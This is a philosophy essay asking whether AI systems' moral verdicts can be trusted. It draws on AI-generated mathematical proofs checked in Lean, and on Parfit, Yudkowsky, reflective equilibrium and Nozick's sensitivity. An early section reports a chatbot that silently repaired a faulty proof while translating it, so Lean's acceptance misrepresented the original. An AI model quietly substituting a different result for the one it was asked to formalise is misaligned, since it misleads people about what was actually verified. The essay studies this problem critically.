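Language models now write proofs that would take experts a long time to check by hand. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing can't last, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than it could be at worst. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a thin needle needs to turn. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day, according to a Chinese news report (张, 2026, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*). Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write proofs for a computer to check.

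Lean checking became routine for OpenAI's results during 2026. In May, one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and nine mathematicians checked the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By August, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model was writing a Lean version of every proof itself. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that a release shortly before the local smoothing proof covered solutions and progress on 372 major problems.

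Unlike a calculator, a language model looks for a proof by steps that nobody specified and nobody has shown to lead to truths. For a proof in Lean this hardly matters, because the soundness theorem applies to the finished proof however the model came up with it. If a model writes ninety-nine bad proofs and one good one, the checker will reject the ninety-nine, so the model and checker together are reliable even if the model alone is not.

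However, the filter checks only what is written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might have concluded that the original was correct.

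Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair if "its" refers to the theorem, but the written paper and the Lean code sometimes prove different intermediate results. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function and the code needs five, so the code's result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

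Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every text in ordinary mathematical language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare an individual text with its translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a new proof checker that tries to make this easier by matching each notion and step in a detailed written proof with a named item in the formal one. The paper offers no test of whether the match is faithful.

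Moral arguments would face the same difficulty. Suppose someone asks a model to translate the argument about the doctor's lie into logical notation and run it through a checker. Translating the argument requires interpreting "decisions that are hers", and the model might also repair a gap in the English version along the way. The checker would then have approved the repaired argument, and a reader who had seen only the English version would still have to examine that version herself.

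### Knowing a theorem that nobody has read through

Suppose a mathematician believes the local smoothing conjecture because Lean accepted a proof she hasn't read. Since the first famous computer proof, philosophers have debated what kind of justification such a person has. In that proof, from 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to roughly 1,500 configurations, which a computer spent over 1,200 hours checking. The referees couldn't repeat the check by hand, so they used a separate program.

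Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem know it empirically, as they would know the result of an experiment. Womack explains that Tymoczko expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and check it. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko compares the computer to Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars who has proved many theorems that others have proved too. Simon later begins to justify some steps by writing that the proof is too long to give but that he has verified it. The other Martians trust these steps and build on his results because they know from experience that he is good at mathematics.

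Womack replies that whether something is a proof is a separate question from whether people can recognise it as one. Appel and Haken's computer carried out a definite list of operations that a person could perform, given a long enough life. She accepts that some uses of computers do bring experiment into mathematics, such as testing whether a large number is prime by a method that relies on random choices and leaves a small probability of error.

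Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that a computer proof can give people *a priori* knowledge, which is knowledge whose justification doesn't rest on experience. Someone who works through a long proof has to rely on her memory of having established earlier steps. She is entitled to rely on it without first testing its accuracy, unless she has a reason for doubt, and her justification for the theorem is still the mathematical reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains an *entitlement* as a right to rely on something, which a person can have without being able to say what gives her that right. Burge thought that a computer that carries out our reasoning for us can play the same role as memory.

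*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997) makes a good objection to Burge's earlier claim that people can gain a priori justification from what others tell them. If someone grasps why Pythagoras's theorem is true while looking at a diagram, and then learns that she hallucinated the diagram, she keeps her justification because she still understands the proof. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben later learns that he hallucinated the conversation, he no longer has any reason to believe the sign is there. His justification depended on having really heard her.

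A mathematician who trusts Lean without reading the proof seems to be in Ben's position. If she learned that she had only dreamed the message on her screen, she would lose her reason for believing the theorem. Burge later withdrew the claim that what others tell us can justify beliefs purely a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that such beliefs always depend at least slightly on perception, because the hearer has to perceive the words. The same seems true of beliefs based on words on a screen.

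Tymoczko therefore seems right that the reader's justification is partly empirical. But Burge noticed that Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage and why it was a good way to check a map, and this matters more for comparing machines. People can inspect a proof checker in a similar way, but not a language model. A language model that merely announces a theorem is therefore a lot like Simon, and people need evidence of its past success before they trust it. If it also supplies a formal proof, they can trust the checker instead.

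Mathematicians already rely on computer-checked proofs. Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016, and an OpenAI model later proved a stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct because there is "supposedly" a Lean version, and adds that he will need time to digest it. In another case, a committee of five physicists examined OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, but they could still be satisfied that the theorem was true.

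A model that merely announces that lying to a patient is wrong is also like Simon, but the Martians could check many of Simon's theorems against their own proofs. We have no list of moral answers that everyone accepts, so it is much harder to tell how often the model has been right.

### Parfit on responding to what has no effects

Non-naturalists can answer the causal objection by pointing to the calculator, a physical thing that can be right about facts that never affected it. Derek Parfit gave an answer of this general kind in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). According to Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012), Parfit accepted that moral facts have no causal effects. He thought that some moral beliefs have *intrinsic credibility*, meaning that they are worth believing in their own right, and that people can respond to this credibility even though it also causes nothing.

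Chappell suggests that people respond to intrinsic credibility simply by having a psychology that disposes them to believe the right things. Natural causes can explain how they came to have that psychology. A calculator responds to the facts about multiplication in the same sense. Its circuits dispose it to display the right products, and its manufacture explains how it got those circuits.

Engineers can state which dispositions a multiplying machine needs and prove that those dispositions yield the right products. Parfit could likewise say that a good moral psychology includes, for instance, a disposition to believe that pain is bad. But he would be relying on his own moral beliefs, and someone with different beliefs would describe a good psychology differently.

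Parfit answered this too, by imagining a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about what the correct time is. Nobody could meet this demand, but that doesn't show that the clock is wrong. Parfit thought it equally unreasonable to demand proof that natural selection gave us some true moral beliefs while forbidding us to assume that any particular moral belief is true.

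This is a fair point about what anyone can demonstrate, and it also applies to calculators, since showing that one multiplies correctly requires arithmetic. It helps less with the problem that moral facts would be causally inert. A clock keeps good time because somebody set it by another clock or a radio signal, in a chain that leads back to observations of the sky or to atomic clocks. We trust the clock partly because we know of that chain. If the non-naturalist is right, no such chain leads back to the moral facts.

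### From calculus to ethics

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies the comparison to AI in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 percent, doubts this. He argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Facts about mathematics, and about what is possible or necessary, are not natural facts, so if the AI can work those out, it could work out the non-natural moral facts too.

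The argument works against anyone who thinks a machine could never learn non-natural facts of any kind. But it also needs the premise that whatever lets a machine learn mathematics would work for ethics. Chappell doubts this in a reply in the comments. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there actually are. Procedural rationality may be enough to expose mistakes about what is possible, if such mistakes are always incoherent, but false moral views don't seem incoherent.

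Parfit's example of a man with *Future Tuesday Indifference* illustrates this. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's agony will hurt as much as agony on any other day, and when Tuesday arrives he minds it as anyone would. His preferences are bizarre, but he can state them without contradicting himself.

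Chappell compares the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a coherent view of the world. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre, and the true one can't be recognised from a distance. Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning can lead us to grasp new truths as well as make our existing beliefs more coherent. He thinks a person who began with Future Tuesday Indifference could come to see by reflection that it is irrational.

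Perhaps some people could, but the success of AI in mathematics isn't much evidence that a machine would. When a model makes a mistake in arithmetic, someone can expose it by deriving a contradiction, counting pebbles or running a proof checker. A model that shared the Chicago doctors' view could be perfectly consistent, and no calculation would correct it. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that GPT-4 could discuss morality as coherently as it discussed other subjects, but the same was true of the doctors.

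### "Right" as the name of a computation

Yudkowsky uses the comparison more radically. On his view, "right" refers to the answer to a fixed question, much as "the product of 19 and 103" does, and moral thinking is an attempt to compute that answer. The question is complicated and nobody can write it out in full, but it includes how to save people's lives, how everyone can have more fun, and how people can have more control over their own lives.

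This fits some familiar facts about moral thought. Someone may see an enslaved man being whipped and conclude that slavery is wrong only later, at home, when she imagines herself in his place. She has made no new observations, just as someone who has counted the pebbles along two sides of a rectangle can multiply to find that it contains 1957 without looking at it again. Two people who think about a moral question separately may reach the same answer, as two calculators do. People also make mistakes, because a tired or biased brain can carry out the computation incorrectly, as a calculator can when a cosmic ray hits it.

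If Yudkowsky is right, the match between moral thinking and moral facts needs no special explanation, because it is true by definition. A calculator that works properly gives the product because that is what we mean by working properly. Similarly, a person whose moral thinking works properly reaches the right answer, because "right" means whatever that thinking would yield if it made no mistakes. The computation that defines "right" is fixed, so a drug that made someone enjoy cruelty would change what her brain computes but wouldn't make cruelty right.

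One problem is identifying the computation. We can tell that 1959 is a mistake because the calculator's makers intended it to multiply. Nobody designed a brain to compute rightness, and its behaviour is compatible with many idealised versions of what it is doing. Suppose a Chicago doctor in 1961 would have changed his mind about silence if he had heard the arguments for candour first, but would have defended silence for life if he had heard the arguments for kindness first. Yudkowsky's view requires an answer to whether one of these outcomes was a miscalculation, but it isn't clear what could determine that answer.

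Yudkowsky's definition ties the word "right" to a computation that humans perform. This explains why human moral thinking would tend to be accurate, but an AI system is accurate only if it performs the same computation or another that gives the same answers. Otherwise, it would be like a machine that adds when we want it to multiply, and even if it worked flawlessly, its verdicts would give us no information about what is right.

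Non-naturalists will reject the definition anyway. They think someone could know the output of any such computation and still sensibly ask whether it is right, as Moore argued about pleasure and goodness.

### What the calculator had that a moral machine lacks

Calculators and proof checkers are reliable about mathematical facts that never causally affected them. Philosophers who deny that numbers exist would describe these facts differently, but they too have to admit that a calculator gets its answers right without any influence from numbers. So the fact that wrongness had no effect on an AI system does not by itself show that the system's moral verdicts are unreliable.

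The explanation of the calculator's success depended on two things that may be missing in ethics. The first is a set of axioms that everyone accepts. The model's argument against the doctor's lie and the Chicago doctor's argument for it would both pass a proof checker, because both are valid, but they start from different premises. Arithmetic hardly ever requires a choice between premises, since nobody seriously proposes rival rules for multiplying 19 by 103.

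The other was a group of designers who could say in advance what a correct output would be. A calculator's specification is short: for any *m* and *n*, show m × n. Suppose a hospital ordered a moral calculator. The engineers could use the AMA's code of ethics as their specification, and they might even prove that the machine always followed the code. But engineers in Chicago in 1961 could have used the rule that most local doctors followed, built a machine that recommended silence, and proved equally well that it met its specification.

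## Valid reasoning needs moral premises

A moral calculator could make no logical errors and still give bad advice, because valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true.

The model's argument against the doctor's lie is valid, but that doesn't settle whether the lie is wrong. A reader who accepts all three premises has to reject the idea that the lie is permissible. But a Chicago doctor in 1961 could have been certain that the lie was kind and therefore permissible. He could agree that it takes a decision from the patient and protects nobody else from harm, and conclude that taking a decision from someone isn't always wrong when it protects nobody else. His argument would also be valid, and it shares two premises with the model's.

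### Two programs that differ by one sign

Imagine two programs that advise nurses. They have the same medical knowledge and the same inference engine, which never makes a mistake. They also share the rule that a nurse ought to choose the better outcome when nothing else is at stake. The anti-pain program starts from the premise that pain is bad, and the pro-pain program from the premise that pain is good.

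Suppose a patient who has just had surgery is in pain at level 8 out of 10. A drug would reduce the pain to 2 and have no other effects. Let the value of an outcome be *s* times the level of pain, where *s* is −1 in the anti-pain program and +1 in the pro-pain program.

| | Anti-pain program (*s* = −1) | Pro-pain program (*s* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of giving the drug | −2 | 2 |
| Value of withholding it | −8 | 8 |
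| Verdict | The nurse ought to give the drug | The nurse ought to withhold the drug |

The two programs' code differs by a single character. Both would score the same on tests of consistency, mathematics or medical knowledge, and a proof checker would accept both derivations. More data wouldn't make them agree. If a new study found that the drug was stronger than doctors had thought, the anti-pain program would recommend it more strongly and the pro-pain program would oppose it more strongly.

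Chappell describes aliens who sincerely believe that pain and suffering are good in themselves, and who find our view as bizarre as we find theirs. Some readers may doubt that anyone could coherently believe this, perhaps because wanting a sensation to stop is part of what makes it pain. Chappell invites them to substitute a less extreme moral error, and the Chicago doctors' view would serve as an example if it was mistaken.

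The two programs may still differ in credibility. Chappell grants that the anti-pain and pro-pain outlooks have the same structure, but he points out that the pro-pain outlook's only fault is that it is wrong about pain, so the correct outlook would have to look just like it in other respects. He also denies that we must consider all coherent outlooks equally likely to be true, as if they were tickets in a lottery. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of the physical mechanism that draws the winner, and no such mechanism selected the moral truth.

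This seems right. A nurse can reasonably be far more confident in the anti-pain program. But her confidence has to come from what she thinks about pain, because the programs are otherwise the same.

### What three good premises are worth

Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident in each of the model's three premises about the doctor. The relevant principle, which Smithies states in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, is that the conclusion of a deductively valid argument is at least as probable as the claim that all its premises are true.

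Each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false. The chance that at least one of them is false is greatest if no two are ever false together, and in that case it is 0.3. So

P(the lie is wrong) ≥ P(all three premises are true) ≥ 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7.

If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The conclusion can be more probable than that, because the lie may also be wrong for a reason that the model didn't mention. Without assuming independence, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.7. This minimum falls as premises are added. With ten premises at 0.9, it is about 0.35 if they are independent and 0 if independence isn't assumed.

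In practice, the premises are unlikely to be equally doubtful. Suppose a reader today is 99 percent sure that the lie takes a decision from the patient, 99 percent sure that nobody else is in danger, and 80 percent sure of the rule that taking such decisions is wrong unless it prevents grave harm to others. The argument guarantees that the conclusion is at least 78 percent probable for her. A doctor in 1961 might have agreed with her about the first two premises but been only 20 percent sure of the rule, and the guaranteed minimum for him would have been 18 percent. Checking the logic can't bring the two closer, because they disagree only about the moral rule.

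They may also have disagreed about the other premises. "The lie takes from the patient decisions that are hers" relies on a moral judgment, though it sounds factual, because which decisions are hers depends partly on what she has a right to decide. The doctor might have thought that how much to tell her was a medical decision and therefore his to make.

A language model picks up its moral premises from its training data, but this doesn't show that they are true.

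### Truths about concepts

If some moral premises were true because of the concepts in them, any system that fully grasped those concepts could work out the premises for itself. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau have proposed that there are such premises, which they call the *moral fixed points*. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, discuss three of them:

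- It is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation.
- It is admirable to express gratitude to a benefactor who made a large sacrifice for purely altruistic reasons.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that the concept of wrongness covers recreational slaughter in much the way the concept of a bachelor covers unmarried men, so that someone who denies that such slaughter is wrong either lacks the concept or has failed to see what it implies. "Wrong" here means wrong unless something outweighs it.

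Evers and Streumer reply with a comparison to religion. A Christian may regard it as essential to her faith that God rewards benevolence. But concepts can't bring God into existence, so they can't make it true that he rewards anything. At most, they make it true that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, can accept this without confusion. No such "if" is needed for bachelors, because being an unmarried man is all it takes to be a bachelor.

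Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that an act is wrong simply by being, for example, recreational slaughter. Evers and Streumer then imagine an "anti-moralist" who lacks our concept of wrongness and has a rival one, *wrong-anti*. It plays the same role in his life as wrongness does in ours, so he avoids acts that are wrong-anti and blames people who commit them. He takes it to be a conceptual truth that *stopping* recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If our concept is enough to make our principle true, his concept should be enough to make his principle true.

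A programmer could protect the pro-pain program from correction in the same way. If she discovered that, by definition, nothing painful can count as "good", she could replace the word with "good-anti" throughout the code, and the program's instruction to the nurse would still be to withhold the drug.

Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, also doubts that any substantive moral claim is a conceptual truth. But even if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, these three fixed points settle few moral questions. The Chicago doctors could have accepted all of them and still kept quiet, since they saw silence as a way of helping someone in distress.

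### Self-evident principles

Other philosophers hold that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that understanding them properly is enough to justify believing them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought it self-evident that one person's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's.

Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, examines Sidgwick's theory and several others on which we can know the basic moral principles without relying on experience. He argues that each theory includes some principles that we can't know in this way or that are too indefinite for the theory's purposes. The pro-pain program illustrates the problem with indefinite principles. Adding Sidgwick's principle to it would change none of its verdicts, because it counts every patient's pain as equally good. A principle that ruled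 out those verdicts would have to be about something as specific as pain, and the program's starting premise about pain would contradict it.

Smithies argues that intuitions need justification themselves. The argument imagines a man who sees teenagers torturing a cat and has a strong intuition that they are doing what morality requires. If a strong intuition were enough to justify a moral belief, the man would apparently be justified in believing this, which Smithies finds hard to accept.

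A defender of self-evidence can answer that the man doesn't properly understand what he is looking at. That may well be true, but we can say so only because we already think torture is wrong. Still, reasons have to end somewhere, and "agony is bad" is a better place to stop than most, because it is hard to think of an argument for it with more certain premises.

### Making judgements fit together

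*Reflective equilibrium* is the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls, the American philosopher who named the method, had people start from their *considered judgements*, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would account for these judgements. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, they can revise either. In the "wide" version, which most philosophers prefer, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology.

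This can correct mistakes. Suppose a doctor in 1961 believes that he may hide a diagnosis from a patient because knowing it would cause her despair. He asks whether a lawyer may hide from a client that she is about to lose her house, and whether he would want his own doctor to keep quiet. If he answers no to both, he must either find a relevant difference between these cases and his patient's or change his mind.

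It is less clear whether the method can help someone who starts far from the truth. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that a person might calmly and confidently judge that morality requires killing people at random. The usual account of considered judgements does not exclude this judgement. The pro-pain program is in a similar position, because its principle and its verdicts about patients already fit together perfectly.

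Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, sums up his version of the objection as "Garbage in, garbage out." If our starting judgements are only biases, the principles that best account for them will be biased too, and removing inconsistencies will only make the biases consistent.

T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's leading defenders, replies that a judgement isn't a considered one unless the person makes it under good conditions for judgements of that kind. We know that good conditions for eyesight include decent light and open eyes, which help by letting the things around us affect what we see. Werner complains that Scanlon never explains which conditions put people in touch with moral facts. If "good conditions" just means whatever conditions do this, it is an open question whether anyone has ever made a considered moral judgement.

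Werner accepts that making judgements cohere could improve them if they were already slightly better than chance, say 51 percent accurate. As a crude illustration, suppose a reasoner follows the majority of 1,001 independent judgements about whether a principle is true. The majority is right about 74 percent of the time if each judgement has a 51 percent chance of being right, but only about 26 percent of the time if each has a 49 percent chance. The same procedure can therefore magnify a slight tendency towards either truth or error. Real moral judgements are also far from independent. Doctors who agree after training in the same tradition provide much less evidence than the same number who reached that view separately.

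According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method think it would be a mistake to filter out bad judgements at the start. Any filter would rely on moral and epistemic standards, and the method is meant to work out which standards to accept. Defenders can compare someone immovably committed to random killing to a scientist immovably committed to creationism, who follows scientific procedure but reaches silly results. Scanlon adds that a person who has conscientiously reached equilibrium isn't necessarily justified in accepting the resulting principles.

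These are good replies to the charge that the method is worthless. But even on these replies, the method can't make up for sufficiently bad starting points. Werner allows one exception. If constructivists are right that moral facts are whatever the method would deliver when properly applied, following it does lead to the facts. Moral realists can't say this, because they think the facts are independent of what anyone would conclude.

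An AI system could apply the method far more thoroughly than a person. Ideally, the method requires considering every principle to which one's judgements might plausibly conform, along with all the relevant arguments, and no human could get through them all. A system that considered a million principles would come closer to the ideal, but it would still need some judgements to test those principles against.

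### From facts alone

Lane uses drink-driving to explain the usual objection to deriving moral conclusions from undisputed facts alone. Accident statistics show that drink-driving kills people, but someone could accept the statistics and still hold, without contradiction, that it is permissible. To conclude that it is wrong, we need a further premise, such as that it is wrong to cause fatal accidents. Philosophers call the general claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" *Hume's Law*, although they disagree about whether David Hume held it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that because we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, we have little choice but to rely on human judgement.

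Hume's Law has some odd exceptions. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This argument is valid, and its premise isn't moral. But to get from its conclusion to the claim that anyone ought to shoot New Zealanders, we would have to learn that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and then Prior's premise would be false.

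Smithies makes a more serious case against Hume's Law, using a variant of Harman's example of the burning cat. From the premise that some teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun, he thinks we can deduce that they are doing something wrong, without adding the general principle that such torture is always wrong. He admits that the argument isn't valid by virtue of its form, which is "P, therefore Q". But the same is true of "This is red, therefore it is coloured", and nobody needs an extra premise for that. We can't demand a further premise for every step, because we would then need another premise to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on forever.

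Smithies still has to explain which steps are acceptable. A step can be unacceptable even if the premise could not be true while the conclusion was false. Whatever contains water contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew that his glass contained water couldn't have deduced that it contained oxygen. Smithies therefore introduces *evidential entailment*. Roughly, P evidentially entails Q if no possible evidence could make P more probable than Q. "It is red" evidentially entails "it is coloured". "The glass contains water" does not evidentially entail "the glass contains oxygen", because the ancient scientist had excellent evidence of water and none of oxygen. Smithies thinks that "they are torturing a cat for fun" evidentially entails "they are doing something wrong".

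If he is right, moral reasoning doesn't have to begin with a moral premise, and it can even produce general principles. Suppose someone is torturing a cat for fun. It follows that she is acting wrongly. So we can conclude, without having observed anyone, that *if* someone tortures a cat for fun, she acts wrongly.

One objection is that few descriptions of an act guarantee that it is wrong. If my friend breaks a promise, he has usually wronged me, but not if he was saving a drowning toddler, and the list of possible excuses is endless. Smithies answers that we often know endless lists of facts. He knows that his office contains no elephants, zebras or waterfalls, although he could never finish the list. In the same way, I can know that my friend had no good excuse.

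Disputed cases are harder for Smithies's account to explain. Two people could know all the relevant facts about Saddam Hussein's crimes and still disagree about whether it was permissible to execute him. Smithies thinks the facts entail an answer, but that people's imperfect ability to make such deductions fails them in hard cases. His account is therefore least useful in these cases, which are the ones where a hospital would most want advice.

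The pro-pain program could use the rule "This relieves pain, therefore it is bad" instead of a premise about pain. Smithies can reply that this rule leads from true premises to false conclusions, so the program's inference engine is faulty after all. That would be a real difference between the programs, but an engineer choosing between the two rules would be no better off than one choosing between the two premises. A proof checker couldn't help her, because it accepts whichever rules its makers built into it. Smithies doesn't offer a general test for such rules, and thinks it unreasonable to demand one. He argues instead that direct deductions explain our moral knowledge better than the alternatives do.

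So Hume's Law may be false as a claim about how people can come to know that torture is wrong. That hardly matters to someone building a moral machine, because she has to put in either a moral premise or a moral rule of inference.

### Whether mathematics has better premises

Mathematicians need premises too, though theirs may seem much better than those in ethics. Justin Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology: The Mathematics Analogy*, argues that the two subjects differ much less than the philosopher James Rachels suggested when he contrasted them by saying that in mathematics there are proofs.

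A proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are, and the model's argument likewise shows that its verdict about the doctor is true if its premises are. So mathematics is in a better position only if its axioms are special in some way.

Mathematical axioms are not always self-evident. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that they are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. Clarke-Doane's example is the Axiom of Replacement in set theory, the theory of collections. Roughly, it states that if we start with a set and use a definable rule to replace each member with some object, the results also form a set. This has surprising consequences about very large infinite numbers, and few people would find it obvious. Its appeal is that it lets mathematicians prove many other things they already find plausible, and accepting an axiom for that reason looks a lot like reflective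 equilibrium.

Experts have also disputed surprisingly basic axioms:

- Hermann Weyl rejected the *least upper bound principle*, on which standard calculus depends. It states that if some number is at least as large as every member of a non-empty set of real numbers, then there is a smallest such number.
- George Boolos wasn't convinced that every set has a *power set*, the set of all its subsets.
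- Edward Nelson even rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor.

None of these men thought that mathematics as a whole was false. Only error theorists deny that 1 + 1 = 2, and Clarke-Doane says the same of the claim that burning babies for fun is wrong. In both subjects, the undisputed claims are too weak to settle the interesting questions. Nelson, for example, could accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and still reject standard arithmetic.

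Clarke-Doane argues that we should compare disagreement in ethics and mathematics only among people who have a view. Counting everyone makes mathematics look less disputed, since most people have argued about ethics and hardly anyone has argued about power sets. Most mathematicians study what follows from the axioms and have no serious opinion about whether the axioms are true. Those who do have an opinion notoriously disagree. Their disagreement may even be more troubling than moral disagreement, because we can often blame moral disagreement on self-interest or religious loyalty, which don't explain why people disagree about sets.

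Harman thought that observation supports mathematics, because science uses mathematics, but doesn't support ethics. Clarke-Doane replies that this argument could support only the mathematics that science can't do without, which probably doesn't include the Axiom of Replacement. He concludes that what we know about how people form mathematical and moral beliefs gives us, if anything, more reason to doubt realism about mathematics than realism about ethics.

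He makes a strong case that the axioms of mathematics aren't self-evident. But people deciding whether to trust a machine care more about its answers than its axioms, and mathematicians agree much more about answers. Someone who doubts the power set axiom will still accept that 19 × 103 is 1957, that there are infinitely many primes, and that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms. In ethics, people disagree even about everyday cases. The Chicago doctors and the people who wrote the AMA's code would have agreed that burning babies is wrong, but they disagreed about what to tell a patient.

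Mathematicians can also settle some disputes in a way the nurse can't, because rival axioms can each be true of a different structure. On a flat surface, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles. Nobody has to decide which geometry is correct, because each describes a different kind of surface. The dispute over whether a set can contain itself may be similar. One theory could describe sets that never contain themselves, and the other a broader family that includes some that do.

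Someone who believes in a single true universe of sets can't accept this *pluralism*. She has to say that one side of the dispute is mistaken, which puts her in much the same position as the moral realist. But mathematicians who accept pluralism can go on working in both systems.

If we take the same approach to the two programs, each correctly describes its own kind of goodness. Giving the drug is then right in the anti-pain sense and wrong in the pro-pain sense. The nurse still has to give it or withhold it, so she needs to know which sense should guide her.

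## Would the system have answered differently if the moral facts had been different?

The anti-pain program has its premise because a programmer typed a minus sign. If pain had been good, it seems, she would have typed the same sign, and the program would have given the nurse the same advice. People can make the same complaint about a language model, since its training text would apparently have contained the same sentences about lying whether or not lying to patients is wrong. The complaint depends only on whether the verdict would have changed if the facts had, so it doesn't require the causal theory of knowledge.

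### Sensitivity

A belief is *sensitive* if, had it been false, the same method would not have produced it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made this a condition of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Write B(P) for "the method produces the belief that P", and read A □→ C as "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". A belief that P is then sensitive when

not-P □→ not-B(P).

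Suppose a thermometer correctly reads 39 °C for a patient with a fever. If her temperature had been 37 °C, it would have read 37, so the reading is sensitive. A broken thermometer that always reads 39 would also give the correct reading today, but it would still have read 39 if she had been well.

*Modal Security* (Clarke‐Doane and Baras 2019) retells an example of Nozick's that shows why the words "the same method" matter. A grandmother looks at her grandson and sees that he is healthy. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was healthy. But she would have been relying on his parents' word instead of her own eyes. Looking at him is still a good way to find out whether he is healthy.

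The model's verdict about one particular lie can be sensitive in much the same way as the thermometer's reading. Suppose the lie is wrong. It could have failed to be wrong only if something else about the case had been different. For example, the patient might have sworn to kill her business partner if she ever learned that she was dying. If the user had mentioned this, the model would probably have dropped both its premise that nobody else was in danger and its verdict. Clarke‐Doane and Baras similarly argue that a belief such as "Hitler was wicked" is sensitive if it is true, because he could have failed to be wicked only by being different in some non-moral way.

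However, a model knows only what its user tells it. Suppose the patient could easily have made her threat in private, without the user ever hearing about it. The lie might then have been permissible, but the model would still have called it wrong. The actual verdict is therefore insensitive by Nozick's standard, but so are some ordinary human beliefs that have nothing to do with ethics. Schechter gives an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and soon afterwards believes it is in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had got stuck in the chute. Most people would say that he knows where the bag is, so sensitivity may be too strict a condition even for knowledge.

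### Principles that could not have been false

The model's verdict also relies on the general principle that it is wrong to take someone's decisions away from her unless doing so prevents grave harm to others. Most realists would say that if this principle is true, it could not have been false.

Their usual reason is that moral facts *supervene* on natural facts, which means two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some natural respect. If this lie is wrong, any possible lie like it in every natural respect is wrong too. So there is at least one necessary truth of the form "whatever has these natural features is wrong", although the list of features might be infinitely long. Realists generally hope that some of these truths are short enough to state.

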